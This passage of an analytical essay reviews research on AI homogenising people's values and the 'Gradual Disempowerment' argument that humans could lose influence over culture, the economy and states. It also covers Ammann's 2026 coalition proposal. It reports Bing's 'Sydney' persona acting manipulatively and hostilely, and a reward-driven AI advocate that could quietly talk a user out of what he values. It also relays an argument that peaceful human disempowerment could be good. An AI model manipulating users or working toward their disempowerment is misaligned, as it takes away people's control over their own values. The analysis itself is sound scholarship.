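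With AI, millions of people may be having much the same conversation, which is a new difficulty. The three models in *Deflecting the Value Compass* were told to help people think through a dilemma without recommending anything, yet all of them shifted people's priorities in the same direction. Each model also gave different people very similar replies to the same dilemma. The replies had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same content, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the messages people wrote. The researchers did not detect that people's value rankings or the advice they wrote became more alike, but they could have missed a modest effect because only 150 people talked to a model, and each had one short conversation.

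Asking models for more original ideas only partly helps. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ideas from separate AI sessions tend to vary less than ideas from separate people, although some prompting methods increase the variety. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompting made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models still clustered together. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues that AI ideas appeal to the average writer, so their use can spread even as it reduces the variety that groups need.

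### Do people's ideas and values converge?

A group's values could also stop developing because models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn them again. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. One AI talks to N − 1 people, who don't talk to each other, and everyone is trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by

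(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is above 1, old opinions outweigh new evidence and the group becomes confident of a false answer. Otherwise, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The result depends on people never realising where the AI's opinions come from. It also concerns facts rather than values, for which the closest thing to new evidence is the experience of living by them.

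Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people discussing four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. An "authority" summarised everyone's views and sent the summary back, and the group converged near one end of the scale on every topic. But a small language model played both the people and the authority, and real people may converge less readily. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises story-writing experiments by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks made up only of AI lost diversity, while networks that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

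Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political or religious concepts in the users' messages. This variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards on all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as would be expected if the loop were real. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

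The researchers call this evidence preliminary, because something else may have changed on the same dates. The messages also show what people use a chatbot for, which is not the same as what they care about. For example, users may have learned which tasks a model does well and stopped trying others.

Variety can also fall without disappearing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors writing with AI, and the diversity of their language dropped at first and then levelled off. Personalisation preserved more diversity, with a final score of 0.17 when the model learned only from each author and about 0.06 when it learned only from the group as a whole.

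Personalisation keeps people different from one another, but George also needs variety within his own life. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Basic B**** Effect*. They had 348 people choose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150 and compared the choices with those of AI agents acting for them. An agent that knew nothing about the person chose much more popular items than the person did, but its set was more varied. An agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose less popular items than the person did. Its set was no less varied in topic, but was narrower on a second measure of variety, by 0.18 standard deviations.

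The agents made narrower choices when they picked one item at a time, as an assistant might in daily life, and when they learned from the person's earlier choices of the same kind. Most personalised agents also failed to pick up how adventurous someone was, so people who chose a wide range for themselves were generally no more likely to get one from their agent. Matz and colleagues did not track whether people's own tastes narrowed, or test agents that discuss their suggestions. George could still turn down the cycling and ask for something more unusual, but he might not think to ask.

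## From individual values to culture and gradual disempowerment

George's assistant and the video platform each have an operator who could change how they work. In reply to Micah Carroll's criticism of her recommender argument, Ammann described a case without one. She argued that an economy full of AI, and accelerated by it, could push people's values in one direction as steadily as a system with a plan to change them, even if no single system has such a plan. She compared this to an "ascended economy", an idea from a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which automated companies come to form self-sufficient parts of the economy.

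Suppose one company uses an AI to design snacks, another uses one to write the advertisements, and a third uses one to decide who sees them. The combinations that make people crave more snacks earn more money and grow. This can happen without any of the three AIs modeling how tastes change, and if one company switched its AI off, a competitor's could replace it.

In January 2025, Ammann and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a much longer argument about systems of this size. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation step by step. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas are equal first authors, and the other co-authors are Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. The paper cites Alexander's essay but not Ammann's 2023 sequence. Ammann's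 2026 essay on the same danger doesn't connect the paper to the sequence either, so any link between them has to be inferred by comparing the texts.

### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to societies as well as to AI. Their argument runs:

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees this.
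2. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
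6. If they all become misaligned together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps the means to stay alive.

The second claim is the least familiar. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reasons to educate them and listen to them. A government funded by oil depends on its citizens less and can more easily ignore them, and profits from AI could have the same effect. The obvious remedy of taxing those profits to pay everyone an income would make people more dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less, which illustrates the fifth claim.

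In this scenario, companies, officials and consumers each hand over a little more control to AI because it helps them at the time, and no AI has to disobey anyone or seize power.

### Why culture has needed people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They follow Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on cultural evolution in treating each of these as a cultural variant that competes with others and can spread only if people adopt it. A recipe may spread because it feeds people well, and a conspiracy theory because it exploits a weakness in how people think.

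This dependence has limited the harm that culture can do. Cultural variants tended to spread when they helped their community prosper, and to disappear when they damaged it so badly that it lost out to its rivals. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, has to keep winning converts or die out. People also steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism, content moderation and promoting particular values.

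Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the limit was always loose. A custom can make most people's lives worse for centuries if it also helps their community win wars. The limit has therefore protected the survival of communities much better than the well-being of their members, and losing it would matter most for cultural variants harmful enough to have destroyed their hosts.

Earlier technologies changed how people made and shared culture, but people still had to take part. AI could eventually replace human thinking in every role. It can already write a song and recommend it, and other AIs may one day make up much of the audience. People have ordinary reasons to let this happen. AI companions offer more patience and affection than most people can get from one another, and generated work is cheap and easy to personalise. Once enough of social life runs through AI, anyone who avoids it misses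 a lot, much as people now need a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

When AI systems create, spread and select culture, variants can succeed because they are easy for AI to understand or pass on, or because they benefit AI systems. For example, an AI history tutor might keep repeating the accounts it reproduces reliably and drop the local stories it garbles. Those stories could disappear even if the pupils would have preferred them.

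But AI also costs money, which for now comes from people. A variant that ruined AI companies' customers would eventually lose its new hosts as well. The old limit disappears completely only if AI systems can support themselves without human customers, so the most extreme version of the cultural argument depends on the economic one.

### Faster selection

Kulveit and colleagues treat speed as a separate danger that would exist even if human taste still determined what spreads. Companies already test two versions of a web page and keep the one that holds attention longer. AI could do the same with political stories or moral doctrines on a far larger scale.

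Suppose the appeal of possible slogans follows a bell curve. The best of 10 slogans will be about 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. If appeal has nothing to do with whether a slogan is true or good for people, the extra searching makes the chosen slogan catchier but no more likely to be true or good for people. The returns also diminish, since a thousand times as many attempts yield only about two and a half times the gain.

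Speed also matters because people need time to learn what to distrust. Society took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned resistance "cultural antibodies". If harmful cultural variants appear faster than people can learn to recognise them, resistance will always come too late. New variants could also displace customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests, before anyone understands what those customs are for.

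### The Sydney persona

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues say that models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting, and that AI companies usually modify their products to prevent this. They think the harm has been small, but they see Sydney as a cultural variant that persists because machines reproduce it easily.

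The example shows culture passing from a model to people and back into other models. It is weaker evidence that AI has changed what gets selected, because people did most of the spreading, and they did it because they found Sydney fascinating. Companies then suppressed Sydney, so human selection still worked. The evidence that Llama 3.1 405B easily imitates Sydney is a Twitter post that the reference list dates to 2023, although Meta released that model in 2024. Models can imitate many characters after a few lines of prompting, so showing that Sydney is unusually easy to imitate would require a comparison with other personas. Sydney is also a pattern of chatbot behavior. It may have changed how people saw AI, but nobody has shown that it changed what they value.

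### Losing influence over culture

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, culture made for people flourishes while people lose influence over the direction of culture as a whole. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. The comparison illustrates the outcome better than the cause, because these peoples lost their position largely through conquest by other people.

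In this scenario, someone might have better films than ever, an AI therapist and AI colleagues, and still have hardly any say in what her grandchildren will believe. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would be less able to limit addictive content and harmful ideologies, though they don't think such a future is obviously bad in itself.

Absolute disempowerment takes two related forms. Culture could develop so fast that people can neither understand it nor benefit from it. It could also harm them, if networks of AI systems controlled most of what they knew about the world and used people as a resource in cultural conflicts they barely understood. In the past, an ideology that turned against people in general needed enough human supporters to keep it going. If AI systems could sustain it instead, it could do more damage before it collapsed, or might not collapse at all.

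### Satisfying preferences that culture has changed

If a culture counts as aligned when people get what they want, it can become better aligned by changing what they want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies, but they say we can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare.

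This reply works well for absolute disempowerment, since people who cannot get food are badly off whatever their culture taught them. It helps less for relative disempowerment, where people are comfortable and the dispute is about what makes a good life.

In a hypothetical town, 80 of 100 residents want live bands in the bars and 20 prefer generated music. If the bars drop the bands, only 20 residents are satisfied. That number could return to 80 because the bars bring the bands back, or because, a generation later, most residents have never heard a band and don't miss live music. Measured satisfaction would be the same in both cases, just as a recommender's accuracy can improve whether it learns users' preferences or steers them.

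Ammann's 2023 criterion of legitimacy could help tell them apart, though neither she nor her co-authors apply it to this problem. The criterion is whether people could direct the change and slow, stop or redirect it. It needs adapting for culture, because nobody directs her own upbringing and no individual has ever controlled a culture. A collective version might be whether a community can still notice how its values are changing, argue about the change and reverse it. The change would be largely legitimate if the residents had debated the question, kept one stage open and gradually lost interest in it. It would be much less legitimate if each bar had switched because its competitors had, and the young had never had a chance to hear anything else.

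On this reading, gradual disempowerment and illegitimate value change overlap. People who can no longer steer their culture have also lost the control that makes changes in their shared values legitimate. When nobody intended those changes, they are value drift in a society, even if no AI system's values have drifted.

Under the collective version, a majority can direct a change that a minority has no power to resist, so it matters who in the community has a say. A strict standard would also condemn much of history, since markets and empires changed people's values without their consent long before AI. Since Ammann allows for degrees of legitimacy, a fairer test is whether AI leaves communities less able to change course than they are now. That would be hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much widely consumed content people still make and how common close relationships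 with AI become, but one couldn't tell from either figure how the town lost interest in its bands.

### Would AI advisers warn people?

A commenter on LessWrong argued that if AI systems truly served their users, powerful people would ask them where things were heading. Shareholders and officials who learned that some arrangement would leave them powerless would then reject it out of self-interest alone. The commenter thought AI might help a few people seize power, but did not think everyone would lose it. One of the authors called this an obvious objection and admitted that the paper had not directly addressed it.

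The author conceded that aligning AI with its users might be enough, and said the main question is how much people lose by cooperating. If a company would lose its market by slowing down, its managers may carry on even though they see the danger clearly. Another participant pointed out that good advice has to reach nearly everyone. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

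Another reply in the paper's defence was that most AI systems will serve institutions. Chief executives and prime ministers often do what their organisations require more than they direct those organisations. A government's AI might tell a citizen that only drastic government reform would stop her from losing influence, then refuse to help because its overseers forbid it.

The reply closest to Ammann's earlier subject concerns what it means to serve someone. People want incompatible things, such as an accurate view of the world and not having to question a cherished belief. An adviser can change which preference a person acts on by stressing one consequence over another. If it defers to an unwise person, she will stay unwise, but if it sets out to make her wiser, it is deliberately changing her values. The participant who raised this observed that she is then no longer fully in control. An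 adviser good enough to prevent gradual disempowerment would therefore have to solve the Value Change Problem first. Ammann's criterion suggests that the adviser could challenge a person's beliefs as long as she could tell it to stop, but some people will do so.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the paper but sees some promise in such advisers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that people will give AIs more and more autonomy because those who refuse will lose to those who don't. He still thinks that asking a well-aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment "could work", provided nobody has taken an irreversible step first. He was partly answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who saw no good reason to expect AIs to collude against people. Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't depend on collusion, and that people would have to cooperate with one another to keep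 control.

### Who would hold the power, and who sets the tastes?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a related objection, that the most convincing versions of the story depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. Its author prefers to treat gradual disempowerment as a way of looking at those two risks rather than as a third. One of the paper's authors replied that requiring misalignment is a very weak condition, since current systems are not aligned. That reply supports the claim that the danger is real, but it gives up some of the paper's distinctive claim that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

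The same critic argued that if people keep far more money than AIs do, they will probably keep their cultural influence too, because they can pay for culture that is good for them. Kulveit answered that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates them. He said that Elon Musk's views, for example, are influenced by anonymous social-media accounts whose owners have less than a ten-millionth of Musk's wealth. The critic responded that people would own the AIs that produce culture. But owners compete for attention, and a company can make clickbait without approving of its effects.

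Another commenter gave a better reason for hope. French aristocrats read Voltaire although he undermined them, partly because so few writers were as witty. If AI makes wit abundant, a group with 1 per cent of the resources might produce work nearly as engaging as its opponents', and people could choose the side they preferred on other grounds. This has partial support if the quality of work follows a bell curve, since the best of 100 attempts would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, against 3.9 for the best of 10,000. But the argument works only while people still prefer culture that is on their side, and Kulveit argues that this preference can change too.

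In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that proposed solutions tend to move the hard part somewhere else. For example, share ownership protects people if the state enforces property rights, the state does so if voters insist, and voters insist if their culture still values it. It is fair to ask for a complete account, but the paper needs one too. The critic pointed out that systems that reinforce one another can also keep one another healthy, and by the paper's own first claim, economies, cultures and states start out fairly well aligned. Another commenter asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible and AIs, rather than shareholders or dictators, end up with power. Without such a story, it is hard to say when these systems would stop keeping one another healthy.

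Commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that aristocrats lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. But aristocrats lost influence to other humans, and could go on living among them as equals. A peaceful transition also would not guarantee that AI successors would value anything worth having.

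### Ammann's position in 2026

Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, published on 19 January 2026 with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 listed as co-author, sketches how things could go well. She fears two failures about equally. In "unilateral domination", one actor, human or AI, becomes strong enough to impose its will on everyone else. In "competitive erosion", nobody wins, but competition wears away everything that doesn't help people compete. Her example of this is gradual disempowerment. She had discussed both dangers on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, released on 7 January. The institute's outline of the interview includes slow AI progress, secure infrastructure and AI-supported bargaining, but does not list changes in human values. In March 2026, the January essay was still the latest entry on Ammann's LessWrong page.

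Ammann proposes building coalitions of people and AIs that can reach agreements which make some members better off and none worse off. She thinks many such agreements fail today because it takes people too much effort to find out what is true, work out what they want, bargain with others and check that everyone keeps their word. AI advocates could make all of this easier, if backed by tools such as secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors. The coalition could then invest in defences that make attacking it unattractive, and in prosperity that makes joining it worthwhile. This depends on defence being easier than attack, which is her best guess, though she says the question is empirical.

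She admits that such bargains can favour the rich. If Alice starts with two units of resources and Bob with one, and both double every year, Bob always has half as much as Alice, but he reaches her current level a year later. She suggests this may be acceptable, which is reasonable for consumption. But influence over a shared culture depends on relative shares, and Bob's share never grows. If Alice is an AI, Bob could become richer every year and remain relatively disempowered.

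The essay discusses values mainly in two places. The first responds to the fear that competition destroys them. Ammann argues that cooperation can itself be a winning strategy, so competition may favour honesty, respect, integrity and pluralism. She writes that many of the values we fear losing are "load-bearing". This is more hopeful than the 2025 paper, and plausible for values that help strangers trust one another. It gives less reason to expect that a love of live music, or care for people who have nothing to trade, would survive. AIs could also be honest with one another without caring about humans.

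The other place is the second cost, working out what one wants. Ammann would reduce it with tools that draw out people's preferences and help them reflect. She asks for a map of a person's preferences clear enough to negotiate with. The 2023 sequence was about how such a map can go wrong, because the assistant changes the person to fit it or the person stops noticing what it leaves out. The essay names neither danger, although tools for reflection could help with both.

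Suppose George's AI advocate negotiates his working hours, and its developer rewards it for reaching agreements that he accepts. It could bargain harder for the free evenings he wants for a choir he has just discovered. Or it could persuade him, over several months, that he doesn't care much about singing. Either way, he would think at the time that the agreement left him better off.
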